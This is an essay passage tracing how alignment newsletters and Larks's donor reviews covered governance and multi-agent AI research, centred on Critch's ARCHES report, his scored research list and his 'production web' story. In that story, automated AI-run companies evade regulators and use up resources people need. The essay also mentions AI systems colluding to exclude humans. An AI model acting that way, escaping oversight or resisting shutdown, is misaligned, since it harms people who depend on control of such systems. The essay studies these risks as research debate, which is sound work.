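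A small share of this essay may mean only that Shah wasn't following a subject. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, gets less space than interacting systems because, as Shah explained, he hadn't kept up with the research and couldn't say how it had progressed. He didn't follow decision theory closely either, and listed posts on it without summarising them. One of those posts is about commitment races, in which agents hurry to bind themselves before their rivals do, so it is multipolar work that adds almost nothing to a word count.

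In the preamble, Shah named several areas he had barely covered, including interpretability, uncertainty estimation and adversarial examples, and said he hadn't been following them. He didn't mention governance. The list was only of examples, so he may have forgotten it, but more likely he didn't think a review of alignment needed to explain leaving out policy. If so, an influential compiler of alignment research considered governance outside the field in early 2020.

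Shah also set out an argument for working on AI safety that he thought the whole community accepted, despite its disagreements. The argument is that superhuman agents don't have to treat humans well, any more than humans have to treat gorillas well. People should therefore have a good technical reason to expect good treatment, and at present they have none. This applies whether there is one such agent or many. But because the reason has to be technical, someone who accepted the argument in that form would look to computer science for a remedy before law or institutions.

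### What Shah thought the newsletter missed

When Larks's donor review for 2020 appeared that December, Shah commented that he looked forward to the series every year and that it starkly showed how much work his newsletter didn't cover. The review covered many organisations working on existential risk, so it included many papers that had never appeared in the newsletter. Shah had said nearly the same about the previous year's edition.

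The comment doesn't divide the missing papers by subject. Some were probably technical, since Shah often passed over agent foundations. But Larks followed several organisations that worked on strategy and policy, and Shah attributed the difference between the two publications to his own focus on the technical problem. In 2019 he had already advised one reader to find the year's most interesting papers in Larks's donor review before looking up their summaries in Shah's spreadsheet, because Larks would offer a different perspective.

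## The donor reviews from 2018 to 2021

Larks wrote four more donor reviews, for 2018 to 2021, on much the same plan as the first two. Each review year still ended in November. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, is one of the main papers on cooperation between AI systems. It came out on 15 December 2020, so it falls in Larks's 2021 review year.

### Which organisations had chapters

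The number of organisations with their own chapters rose from six in 2017 to nineteen in 2020 and twenty-three in 2021. Several of the newcomers were founded after 2017. Ought, which studied how to break hard questions into easy ones, dates from 2018, as do the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford and AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) dates from 2019.

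By 2020, Larks's review had a chapter on the Foundational Research Institute, whose staff had asked Larks to include it. The institute had moved from Germany to London and become the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Its staff give priority to preventing suffering, an ethical view that Larks thought "quite misguided", though thoughtfully pursued. Larks noted in 2021 that much of CLR's work was about avoiding conflict between agents. No other organisation in the last two reviews had this as its main AI subject.

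More groups worked on governance. The table shows how many pieces of research Larks discussed in the most relevant chapters. A zero means the organisation had a chapter with none of its own research in it, and a dash means it had no chapter.

| Organisation | Main AI work | Pieces in 2020 | Pieces in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Mixed, with a governance group until 2021 | 23 | 7 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Governance | – | 8 |
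| CSER | Governance and other existential risks | 10 | 5 |
| GCRI | Governance, ethics and other catastrophes | 4 | 6 |
| CSET | Security policy | 2 | 14 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Ethics and policy, mostly near-term | 8 | – |
| AI Pulse | Law and policy | 0 | – |
| Center for Long-Term Resilience | British government policy | – | 0 |
| CLR | Conflict and cooperation | 3 | 5 |

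GovAI was previously FHI's governance group. It left Oxford University in 2021, partly for more independence and partly so that Dafoe, its founder, could take a job at DeepMind. A count of organisations would include one more governance group that year, although the same people had already been publishing on the subject inside FHI.

Larks still assigned papers by first author, which explains the zero for the Center for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. Its founders helped write *Future Proof* (2021), a report on how Britain should prepare for extreme risks, but the report appears in the chapter on FHI because its first author was the philosopher Toby Ord. Larks thought the think tank was unusually good at getting researchers' ideas to the British government, which a count of papers doesn't measure.

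The 2021 review had no chapters on Leverhulme, AI Pulse (a group at UCLA's law school) or Median Group (a small strategy organisation). The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supplies university groups with engineers and other help, moved to a section on funders and support organisations. The eight additions included three groups doing technical safety research, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research. The other five were GovAI, the Center for Long-Term Resilience, Lightcone Infrastructure, Rethink Priorities and a Stanford initiative on existential risk. So the number of governance groups held fairly steady while the number of technical groups grew, and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) remained the only group devoted to conflict and cooperation.

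CSET, a policy think tank, started with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field. Larks estimated that Open Philanthropy spent about $68.5 million on AI in 2021, with over two-thirds of it, $47 million, going to CSET. This is hard to reconcile with a claim that the field's funders neglected governance, though Larks described CSET as focused mainly on near-term issues. CLR spent about $1.1 million in 2020, compared with $7.5 million at MIRI and $300,000 at GCRI.

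### The topic tags

By 2020 Larks was giving each piece of research a topic tag, so readers could search by subject instead of by organisation. Larks called the tags "un-scientifically-chosen" and advised readers to search for more than one, since a piece might fit several.

| Review | Number | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 19 | Agent foundations, amplification, capabilities, corrigibility, decision theory, ethics, forecasting, GPT-3, IRL, misc, near AI, other existential risks, overview, politics, RL, strategy, textbook, transparency, value learning |
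| 2021 | 21 | Agent foundations, amplification, capabilities, community, ethics, fiction, forecasting, game theory, interpretability, IRL, near term, obstruction, other, overview, policy, robustness, scenarios, short term, strategy, translation, value learning |

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns from rewards. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), it infers people's values from their behaviour. Corrigibility means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off.

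In 2020, Larks had no tag for research on several agents and put CLR's two papers on the subject under agent foundations, including Jesse Clifton's *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (2020). In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody would gain by changing their own strategy alone. Bargaining problems often have many equilibria, some much worse than others. Clifton pointed out that if different teams build AI systems with different starting beliefs, the systems may end up in one of the bad ones. Larks illustrated this with a battle between Saxons and Vikings that happens because the Saxons wrongly think the Vikings are bluffing.

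The other paper, by Clifton and Maxime Riché, is about how AI teams could cooperate in building systems that will cooperate with each other. They experimented with a learning version of tit-for-tat, the strategy of treating an opponent as it last treated you.

The 2021 review had a game theory tag, and Larks used it for six pieces. Four came from CLR:

- Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied people who send agents to play a game for them. Each person can forbid some moves or give the agent altered goals, in the hope of an outcome at least as good for everyone. Larks objected that people competent enough to arrange this might not need agents.
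- Julian Stastny and colleagues examined games in which the players want different things and more than one cooperative outcome is possible. Existing training methods struggled with them.
- Clifton proposed that agents share their models of the world before they bargain, because they might otherwise fight over a misunderstanding.
- In another piece, Clifton argued that an agent may be unable to work out from an opponent's behaviour how determined the opponent is, and that this too could lead to conflict nobody intended.

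One of the remaining two papers, from FHI, was about drawing games as networks of causes, which might show when agents have an incentive to deceive. The other, from CHAI, was about how an agent can encourage cooperation while limiting its losses if others don't reciprocate.

Even in 2021, the tag didn't cover all the multipolar work. Larks filed *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and a shorter companion article under strategy, in the chapter on GovAI, and filed a post by Critch on multipolar failures under scenarios. The year before, Larks had filed Critch's agenda ARCHES under overview. Over the two years, multipolar research appeared under five tags.

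### Counting the tagged work

The next table counts every piece of research with its own paragraph. It leaves out a job board that Larks also tagged, and counts Dafoe's two articles as one piece because they share a paragraph. The multipolar column uses the rule from the first two reviews instead of the tags.

| Review | Pieces | Strategy | Politics or policy | The two tags together | Multipolar, under any tag |
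|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 107 | 16 | 11 | 27 (25%) | 3 (3%) |
| 2021 | 109 | 15 | 18 | 33 (30%) | 8 (7%) |

Larks put most of the governance research under strategy or politics, but also used those tags for much else. In 2020 the strategy tag covered an article on the moral claims of digital minds, a post on alien life and the announcement of a support service for new researchers. The politics tag covered a report on the danger of malevolent leaders. Larks also put some governance work under other tags. An argument for banning autonomous weapons was under near AI, and the forecasting tag covered a paper on the governance implications of systems that need less data.

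If the pieces are sorted by subject instead, leaving out general ethics and work on other disasters as in the earlier counts, about 18 were on governance and strategy in 2020 (17% of the total) and 24 in 2021 (22%). Another coder could easily add or remove several pieces, but the shares for 2016 and 2017 were only 9% and 6%, so governance research very probably made up a larger share of the later reviews.

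It is less clear that policy work grew between 2020 and 2021. CSET accounts for two of the eleven politics pieces in 2020 and six of the eighteen policy pieces in 2021, so more than half of the increase came from one think tank. Larks read CSET more thoroughly in 2021, discussing fourteen of its papers, compared with two in 2020. Those two were almost certainly a small fraction of what CSET, which had tens of millions of dollars, had published.

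The multipolar share barely moved, from 3% and 5% in the first two reviews to 3% and 7% in the last two. The number of pieces rose from two or three to eight, but half of those eight came from CLR, and without them the 2021 share would be about 4%. The persistently low share supports the critics, but Larks concentrated on research by organisations that might want donations and gave little attention to anyone else. A university laboratory that studied groups of learning agents but had no connection with a safety organisation would probably not appear.

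Larks also covered large organisations less thoroughly than small ones. Larks explained that a small charity that published a single report would have all its output reviewed, while the chapter on CHAI was only a sample of what seemed most interesting. The shares therefore partly reflect Larks's tastes, which didn't favour strategy.

Larks also cited Riedel and Deibel's count of citations from 2016 to 2020. They separated technical AI safety from what they called meta-AI-safety, roughly research about the risk and how society should deal with it. FHI had by far the most citations for meta-AI-safety, followed by GCRI, and Larks named both CSER and Leverhulme as third. The ranking confirms that a recognisable body of non-technical research existed by 2020 and that a few British and American institutes produced much of it. Larks didn't report how the two categories compared in size.

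### Where structural risk went

Structural risk had no tag in either year, and the research closest to it was scattered. One example, which Larks tagged as forecasting, is a 2020 post by Sam Clarke at FHI. It analysed how a society could gradually lose control of its future without any single AI system seizing power, and used historical examples to describe ways a bad arrangement can become permanent. Larks found the main argument plausible but thought some examples were too simple. For instance, Larks considered climate change a poor comparison because regulated utilities face very different incentives.

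Another is a post about the coronavirus pandemic by Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher. Western governments had failed to act on a fairly slow and clearly predictable danger, and she suggested that they might fail in the same way if AI advanced gradually. Like the previous example, her post was not about a malfunction or a criminal. Larks tagged it as strategy.

Larks tagged papers on other structural questions "near AI" or "near term", two tags for subjects that Larks mostly considered a distraction. Larks thought fears of unemployment were exaggerated, at least until AI could do everything people can, and considered algorithmic bias an essentially political concern. When Katya Klinova and Anton Korinek recommended in 2021 that AI developers analyse how their work would affect the labour market, Larks replied that it was a mistake to ask engineers to manage the economy in this way.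 Larks included these papers in the reviews, but a donor who followed Larks's advice would have had little reason to fund more research on these subjects.

### Larks's view of policy, and the donations

In 2020 and 2021, Larks made much the same case against campaigning for regulation as in 2017, but added that strict safety rules had nearly ended progress in nuclear power, greatly harming the climate.

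The 2021 review made the alternative more explicit. Larks hoped that a growing share of AI researchers would care about safety and choose safer techniques voluntarily, under pressure from workers, managers and investors. Larks wrote that this plan "does not operate via politicians, governments or voters", but admitted that it had weak spots, such as China.

Larks had also become less enthusiastic about strategy research since praising Bostrom and Baum in 2016. In both years Larks wrote that many such papers "do not add terribly much incremental value", and suspected that people already in the field would write them without special funding. Roughly a quarter of the pieces in these reviews were still tagged as strategy or politics, so Larks evidently didn't exclude such work for being less valuable.

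Larks still praised individual papers, and in 2021 called five pieces excellent. One of them, *AI & Antitrust* (2021) by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, examined whether proposals for AI companies to cooperate on safety would be legal under European Union competition law. To prevent a dangerous race, OpenAI had promised that if another company came close to building artificial general intelligence, OpenAI would help that company instead of competing with it. Hua and Belfield argued that the promise could break the EU's ban on agreements that restrict competition, especially if the companies were market leaders and made the arrangement late in the race. The paper is about structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because a law with a reasonable purpose could push careful companies into racing.

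Larks thought the authors' arguments were gloomier than their conclusion, and listed options they hadn't considered, including pushing for weaker antitrust laws. Larks evidently distrusted lobbying for new restrictions on AI more than lobbying for other changes to the law.

In 2020 Larks was less enthusiastic about the Windfall Clause, a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues that AI companies commit now to sharing any enormous future profits. Larks didn't expect it to reduce existential risk much, and preferred ideas such as encouraging AI companies to merge. Having fewer competing developers would be one way to address multipolar risk, though Larks didn't present mergers that way.

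In 2020 Larks instead planned a significant gift to CHAI, another to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals and small projects, and probably one to BERI. The gift to BERI would indirectly benefit CSER, one of the groups BERI supported. Larks admitted having been harsh on CSER in the past because much of its work seemed irrelevant, but thought its focus and productivity had improved a lot. In 2021 Larks gave only to the Long-Term Future Fund and named BERI as the likely second choice.

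So Larks chose no governance or cooperation group as a recipient in either year, whereas GCRI had received money in both 2016 and 2017. Funding circumstances could explain this for most of the groups, whatever Larks thought of policy. CSET had plenty of money, GovAI wasn't actively asking for any, and in 2021 Oxford University had barred FHI from fundraising. GCRI did want donations, but it had reserves for about a year and a half, and Larks was generally sceptical of charities that wanted much larger reserves.

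CLR's absence from the conclusion of the 2020 review is harder to explain in this way. CLR was asking for money that year with reserves for only about seven months, and Larks's method was designed to detect that sort of urgency. Larks most likely left it out because of a disagreement with its ethics. If so, the one organisation specialising in conflict between AI systems lost a potential donor for reasons unrelated to that subject.

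### Why the series stopped

Larks published no review for 2022, although the December 2021 review included an appeal for a research assistant for the next one. There was more to cover each year and Larks had less time, so Larks was spending "more time just collecting dispersed information and less time being analytical". The assistant would have emailed organisations, searched their websites and filled in the spreadsheet.

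Larks had once held strict standards on conflicts of interest, but by 2021 had many conflicts and an ethical obligation not to disclose them. Larks told readers to assume a conflict with every organisation reviewed. When one reader suggested at least marking each conflict as mild or strong, Larks answered that even revealing which organisations were affected would be a problem.

The reviews had also become less useful for their original purpose of comparing charities for donors. Many of the organisations that Larks considered best were companies or already had enough money, and others disclosed too little to be judged. A reader of the 2020 review found that only four of seventeen leading organisations were publicly asking for donations. Someone from the Future of Life Institute objected that its policy research was still short of funds, and called the idea that the field had enough money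 potentially dangerous.

Some donors relied on the reviews. One commenter had used the 2020 review to assess organisations quickly when a donation-matching scheme opened, and another said it had made them more inclined to give to the Long-Term Future Fund. When the series ended, donors lost a yearly comparison of what each organisation had published, what it had spent and how long its reserves would last. They also lost a feature introduced in the 2021 review, for which Larks had asked organisations where they would send money if not to themselves. The organisations named the Long-Term Future Fund most often, by a wide margin.

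When Larks's reviews ended, researchers lost a critic who read about a hundred pieces a year and gave opinions on most of them. Larks thought the field's habit of silently ignoring weak papers forced each newcomer to discover the weaknesses alone and could damage the field's reputation, but admitted to mostly following it.

Anthropic's first publication missed the cut-off for the 2021 review by one day, and Larks held it over for the following year. The donor reviews therefore have a chapter on Anthropic but cover none of its research. Shah's newsletter stopped seven months after Larks's last review, and nothing more appeared in any of the four series until the first shallow review in November 2023.

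## The argument over neglected multi-agent research, 2020 to 2021

Larks's last two reviews contained little multipolar research, but they covered the main argument that the field needed more of it. Critch, whose papers on cooperation and bargaining Larks had discussed in 2016 and 2017, made this argument in three works published between May 2020 and March 2021: a long report, a scored list of research areas and a set of stories about how humanity might die out.

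### Counting the humans and the AI systems

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, described 29 technical research directions that might help prevent human extinction. Krueger was then at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. He and Critch treated the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand a task to one or more AI systems. They sorted the research by how many people delegate and how many systems they delegate to, always giving the number of people first.

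| Case | Example | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | A manager gives instructions to one AI assistant | 12 |
| Single/multi | A company runs a fleet of delivery robots that have to work together | 8 |
| Multi/single | A committee oversees one powerful system, and needs to discuss shutting it down without the system finding out | 5 |
| Multi/multi | Two self-driving cars meet, and each must protect its own passenger while respecting the other car | 4 |

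An organisation counts as a single human if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one. Machines count as separate systems if much more information flows within each than between them.

Critch and Krueger argue for looking beyond single/single research, but their report lists more directions under it than under any other case. One reason is that when a direction was useful in several cases, they filed it under the simplest. For example, methods for seeing how a system reaches its decisions are under single/single, though they would also help rival companies check each other's systems. Counting the directions therefore underestimates how much of the report bears on groups.

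Critch and Krueger also compared their report with five technical agendas published between 2014 and 2018. Four of them, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), did not directly address AI systems that serve several people or organisations. The other, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), touched on the problem in a section on law and ethics. The sample is small, and the comparison is more about several humans than several AI systems, but it is direct evidence that research agendas tended to leave this problem out.

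Critch and Krueger's case for correcting the emphasis starts with what would happen if a company built a powerful AI system that reliably did what the company wanted. Governments and other outsiders would demand a say in how the company used it, and the company's own leaders might disagree over the same question. The company could also make money by selling copies, while its competitors tried to build something similar. Before long, many people would be delegating to many systems. They called this prediction the multiplicity thesis.

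If the thesis is correct, single/single research helps later research but can do harm when companies deploy the results. A breakthrough might let every company run its own obedient AI before anyone understood how such systems would affect each other. Critch and Krueger didn't claim to know how badly this would go. They found hope in the Montreal Protocol, which countries signed in 1987 to ban chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But they also cited the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the trading programs of competing firms contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices. They thought it wise to prepare either way, because nobody could learn from a mistake that caused human extinction.

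They also avoided making the argument depend on superintelligence. Their term "prepotent" describes AI that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and that humanity couldn't stop. A collection of systems could be prepotent together even if no single system was.

### The scored list

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020), Critch rated ten areas in which people were already publishing. He gave each area marks out of ten, which he described as entirely subjective.

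The "helpfulness" column gives Critch's estimate of how much new contributions to an area would reduce the risk of extinction or something comparably bad, allowing for harmful uses of the results. "Educational value" is how much a researcher worried about that risk would gain from studying the area. The "neglect" columns rate the gap between the area's technical progress and the progress Critch thought necessary in 2015, 2020 and 2030. The 2030 ratings were forecasts.

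| Area | Simplest case | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to new conditions | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
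| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

"Zero" means that the research needn't involve a human at all.

Critch gave a surprisingly low mark to multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents to interact. He expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, which might endanger society. He saw more promise in getting separately trained agents to cooperate, but even this could help machines collude and exclude humans. He rated the field higher for education because it shows researchers how hard it is to make groups of agents behave well.

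Critch's complaint was therefore about the kind of multi-agent research being done as well as the number of papers. Doubling the entries under the newsletter's heading for groups of agents would not have satisfied him if most of the additions were about training teams of robots. He rated work on how people share control of AI more highly, but a compiler might file much of that work under fairness or policy, or leave it out.

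Computational social choice studies how algorithms can turn the preferences of many individuals into a group decision, as a voting system does. Critch expected companies to sell powerful AI widely once they could make it serve individual users, and he expected society to then change too fast for humans to monitor. He thought algorithms would have to help hold other algorithms to account, and that computational social choice was the most mature source of ideas for doing this.

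Accountability research makes it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what their machine-learning systems do. Critch compared AI companies with drug companies, which need permission to create synthetic viruses, must follow standard safety procedures and face outside audits. He saw no similar rules for dangerous AI in a private laboratory. The area had low educational value only because it contained so little technical work.

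Critch gave preference learning, in which a system learns what people want, the lowest mark for helpfulness. He thought its likeliest use was to model consumers well enough to sell them things, so industry would pay for it anyway. He extended the objection to alignment in general, arguing that progress would let companies deploy powerful systems sooner and leave governments less time to agree on treaties. He forecast that preference learning wouldn't be neglected at all by 2030. The 2024 shallow review estimated that more than 1,000 FTEs were working on tuning models by human feedback and similar methods, which suggests he was right about where the effort would go.

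Agent foundations scored only 3 for helpfulness, but it had the highest marks for educational value and for neglect in 2020. Critch estimated that MIRI, with its small staff, accounted for about half the world's progress on it. He valued the subject because societies may run AI systems an enormous number of times. If an operation happens a million times and the risks are independent, each operation must be about 99.99994% safe for there to be even a 55% chance that nothing goes wrong.

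The high marks rested on a theory about how technical research affects politics. A government finds it hard to demand something of companies if they can say it is impossible. That excuse is weaker if computer scientists have already published a method for meeting the demand, or are a year from one instead of ten. Critch considered preparing such methods the most important thing a computer scientist could do to prevent extinction. A count of papers on law and policy would miss this work, because it is technical even though it is done for the sake of governance. Interpretability received its 8 partly for its value to governance, since organisations that rely on AI may need to see into one another's systems before they can cooperate.

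### The production web

The scored list didn't explain how humanity might actually die out. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, told several stories in which no single human or machine causes the extinction. The main one concerns what he called a production web:

1. Researchers publish a new algorithm, and software companies use it to make assistants for managers. The assistants prove good enough to do most of the managers' work.
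2. Companies that automate their decisions act and negotiate faster. Their competitors have to automate too or fall behind.
3. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with each other. Together they can supply everything they need without any company outside the group.
4. Software and robots replace nearly all their remaining workers. The companies pursue a mixture of profit, size and market share, which their software learned by imitating human executives.
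5. People get excellent products at very low prices. Regulators can no longer follow what the companies are doing, and it is hard to bring a legal case against firms that seem to benefit every customer.
6. By the time people realise that the companies' goals aren't compatible with human survival, they depend on the companies for their basic needs and can't shut them down.
7. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

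Critch and Krueger sketched an earlier version in 2020, in which autonomous corporations take over mining, oil drilling, forestry and manufacturing until people have nothing to offer the machine economy in trade.

Critch also told a version of the production-web story in which engineers lose their jobs before managers, and it ends much the same way. Competitive pressure to produce drives both versions, regardless of which company or machine does what. He called such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process. Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group* quoted his definition of these processes as "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts". He gave wars and economies as obvious examples. The danger in the production web is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because if one company grew cautious and slowed down, another would take over its business.

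### What the critics answered

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had been working at OpenAI, was the most persistent critic. He replied to both posts.

Critch had seen two main ways alignment could help prevent extinction. It could serve as a metaphor for matching AI's global effects to human survival, or developers could use it to govern powerful systems designed to make the world safer. Critch rejected the second use as essentially an attempt to take over the world. In the comments on *Some AI research areas*, Christiano objected that this left out the ordinary reason for the research. He argued that AI systems may try to do things that nobody wants, which would be very bad if they were much more competent than humans, and that developers who can control what their systems are trying to do are less likely to cause this. Christiano also opposed taking over the world to make it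 safer, but he thought Critch's description of the second use was a bit of a leap, since aligned systems could instead help people negotiate and draft agreements.

Christiano then described how a world of many aligned systems might work by default. Companies and governments would use AI as they use employees now, and AI systems could represent individuals in markets and democracies. If society became too complicated for people to follow, they would need systems that could understand it and represent their interests faithfully. He considered building such systems a single/single problem.

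Christiano replied similarly to the production web. A company with aligned software, he argued, would also be fully automated and efficient, and would join the same network of trades. He asked at what point it would start using its resources against the interests of its own shareholders, who need oxygen as much as anyone. In Critch's story the companies' software has learned to pursue size and market share, so Christiano could reasonably say that the story described an alignment failure, and that solving alignment would largely prevent it.

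Critch answered that amplifying everyone's individual power doesn't automatically make a society healthier. Suppose ten companies share a river, and each has an aligned AI that does exactly what its owner wants. Polluting the river earns a company $10 million and does $2 million of damage to each of the ten, including the polluter. Every AI correctly advises its owner to pollute. When all ten do so, each gains $10 million but loses $20 million, which leaves it $10 million worse off than if nobody had polluted.

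Christiano's side has a good response to this example, which is that the same assistants could warn their owners what was about to happen and draft an agreement that all ten would want to sign. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether people could make and enforce such agreements fast enough, at the scale of a world economy run by machines. Critch doubted that existing laws were adequate. He wanted designers to make AI systems fit into society from the start by making them transparent and visibly fair. He thought the most likely kind of catastrophe came from problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators, and noted that Dafoe would call this structural risk.

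Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how companies decide when to release a product. Critch assumed that they wait until it reaches a certain level of reliability, so better research brings the release forward without making the released product safer. Christiano thought companies weigh several qualities together, such as reliability and speed, so they might use an advance in reliability to release something safer but slower. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in practice that he could treat it as the only factor. Neither offered data on real releases, although much of Critch's low opinion of robustness and alignment research depends on his assumption.

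Daniel Filan thought Critch was too trusting of public demands for regulation, which are often unjust or serve the established companies in an industry. He hoped researchers would support only the legitimate demands. But he agreed that giving more people influence over AI companies would probably reduce the risk of extinction, because nearly everyone wants to survive and outsiders may be less biased about a company's technology. Sammy Martin defended Critch's priorities. He argued that experiments with learning agents might reveal that AI systems fail to coordinate in some unfamiliar way that a particular regulation could prevent, and he saw no reason to rely entirely on alignment to stop this. Christiano answered that he wasn't proposing to rely entirely on alignment, but wanted to know why Critch considered the alternative much more important even before taking neglect into account.

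Christiano thought most technical safety researchers should work on getting one system to do what its developers want. He also ranked improving institutions among the most important things anyone could do, but he expected that most of this work wouldn't look like AI research and doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. If he was right, a review of technical alignment with very little on governance or groups would reflect a sensible division of labor. On Critch's view, the same review would mostly list work that industry was going to fund anyway, and would omit work that only people concerned about extinction were likely to start. Critch discussed what industry would and wouldn't solve on its own in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*.

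### Cooperative AI gains an institution

While this argument was going on, a larger group with stronger ties to industry was making a related case to machine-learning researchers. Dafoe and seven co-authors, several of them at DeepMind, published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* in December 2020. They asked how AI could help people and machines with different goals to find arrangements that benefit everyone, and grouped the problems under four headings:

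- understanding what others want and are likely to do;
- communicating with them;
- making promises that others can rely on;
- building institutions, such as rules and reputations, that reward cooperation.

A self-driving car merging into traffic, for instance, may do better if it can commit itself in advance to letting another car through.

Unlike Critch, Dafoe and his colleagues didn't base their case on extinction, and their subject included the multi-agent learning that Critch rated so low. They also went further by creating the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds this research and began in 2021 with $15 million. That was more than thirteen times what the Center on Long-Term Risk had spent in 2020, though only about a quarter of the sum that launched CSET. Donors therefore hadn't ignored multipolar research entirely, but the grants would take some years to lead to papers that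 a review could count.

The foundation had no chapter of its own in Larks's review for 2021, probably because a new funder had little research to assess.

### How the reviews received the argument

The first notices of Critch and Krueger's report emphasised different parts of it. CHAI's *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* (2020) mentioned the 29 directions and the idea of prepotence, but not the classification by numbers of humans and AI systems. According to a comment on *AI research considerations for human existential safety*, the report's page on LessWrong, the summary in Shah's newsletter covered the introduction and the classification, but left out the directions because they would have made it too long.

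Each of the four texts was the main subject of an issue of the newsletter. The table shows this coverage and where Larks put each text.

| Text | Newsletter issue | Donor review | Larks's chapter | Larks's tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Krueger's report | 103 | 2020 | CHAI | Overview |
| Critch's scored list | 128 | 2020 | CHAI | Strategy |
| *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* | 133 | 2021 | GovAI | Strategy |
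| Critch on multipolar failure | 146 | 2021 | CHAI | Scenarios |

In the introduction to the donor review in both years, Larks recommended Critch and Krueger's report to readers who wanted to contribute technically. Larks said the report made distinctions Larks hadn't seen clearly drawn before, and highlighted its argument that single-agent problems deserve less attention because profit-seeking companies are more likely to solve them. Larks was struck that Critch gave little credit in the scored list to agent foundations and value learning, which Larks had long thought central. Larks also found Critch credulous about near-term subjects such as fairness, and too ready to welcome a European privacy law just because it was regulation.

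Larks distinguished *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* from alignment work, explaining that it was about humans and AIs with different goals and knowledge rather than getting an AI to do what its owner wants. Much of the paper seemed to Larks to be about human coordination, with little on possibilities unique to machines, such as two AIs rewriting themselves to pursue a joint goal.

Larks's strongest objections were to the production web. In standard economics, competition that forces every company to be as efficient as possible is very good for customers. Larks couldn't see how it would lead to extinction, since companies under that much pressure couldn't spend money on fortifying their factories or risk antagonizing a humanity that their own products had made rich. In the best version of the story Larks could construct, the companies were taking advantage of weak property rights, for instance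 by using up clean air that nobody owned. The remedy then might be something like a carbon tax. In the example of the ten companies on the river, a tax of more than $8 million on each polluter would make polluting unprofitable. But the tax works only if a government can detect the pollution and enforce payment, and in Critch's story regulators have already lost track of the companies.

The reviewers noticed the argument, and Larks recognised some of it as new. Readers noticed it too, as LessWrong's "Best of 2020" label on Critch's scored list shows. But Larks didn't create a tag for multipolar research or for AI that serves several parties, and a reader who searched the 2021 review by its game theory tag would have missed both *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and the production web.

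The reviewers may still have understood the case for changing the field's priorities. Shah wrote a single opinion for the newsletter on both Critch's multipolar stories and a story by Christiano about failed alignment. He thought that each kind of story needed failures of both coordination and alignment, and would be much less plausible if either were missing. He thought a researcher's own interests were a better guide to which problem to work on than any difference in importance. All else being equal, he guessed that one more technical researcher would do more good working on alignment.

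## From donor reviews to indexes of research agendas, 2022 to 2024

Shah's newsletter ended in July 2022, and the first shallow review came sixteen months later. In between, readers who wanted to know who was working on what had to rely on one-off guides. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, 2022) partly filled the gap with short accounts of 24 organisations, researchers and projects.

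### The overview of 2022

Larsen wrote most of the overview during a summer training programme for alignment researchers. He and Lifland estimated the number of staff for most entries and gave an opinion on nearly every approach. They listed Larks's reviews and Critch's scored list among earlier overviews, but unlike Larks, they didn't compare research with budgets.

Two of the 24 entries are about multipolar problems. One is the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), with 5 to 10 FTEs. Its entry describes its game theory work as mainly about multipolar scenarios. The other is Encultured, Critch's new company of about three people, which was making a multiplayer online game as a place to test AI systems. A well-aligned system should be able to play without ruining the fun or taking over the game world, even if it were capable of doing so. Critch was worried about a race in which every developer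 wants to spend longer on safety checks but fears that a rival will release first. A standard test that exposed failures would be one part of preventing this.

Larsen didn't see how the game would help. He expected that by the time researchers saw the hardest problems, an AI would already be powerful enough to control the world, so nobody would get a second chance. He conceded that the game might be really helpful if AI improved slowly and its failures were obvious and fairly easy to fix. His objection is unusually direct evidence for the critics' explanation of the neglect, because he doubted a multipolar project on the basis of the single-agent picture.

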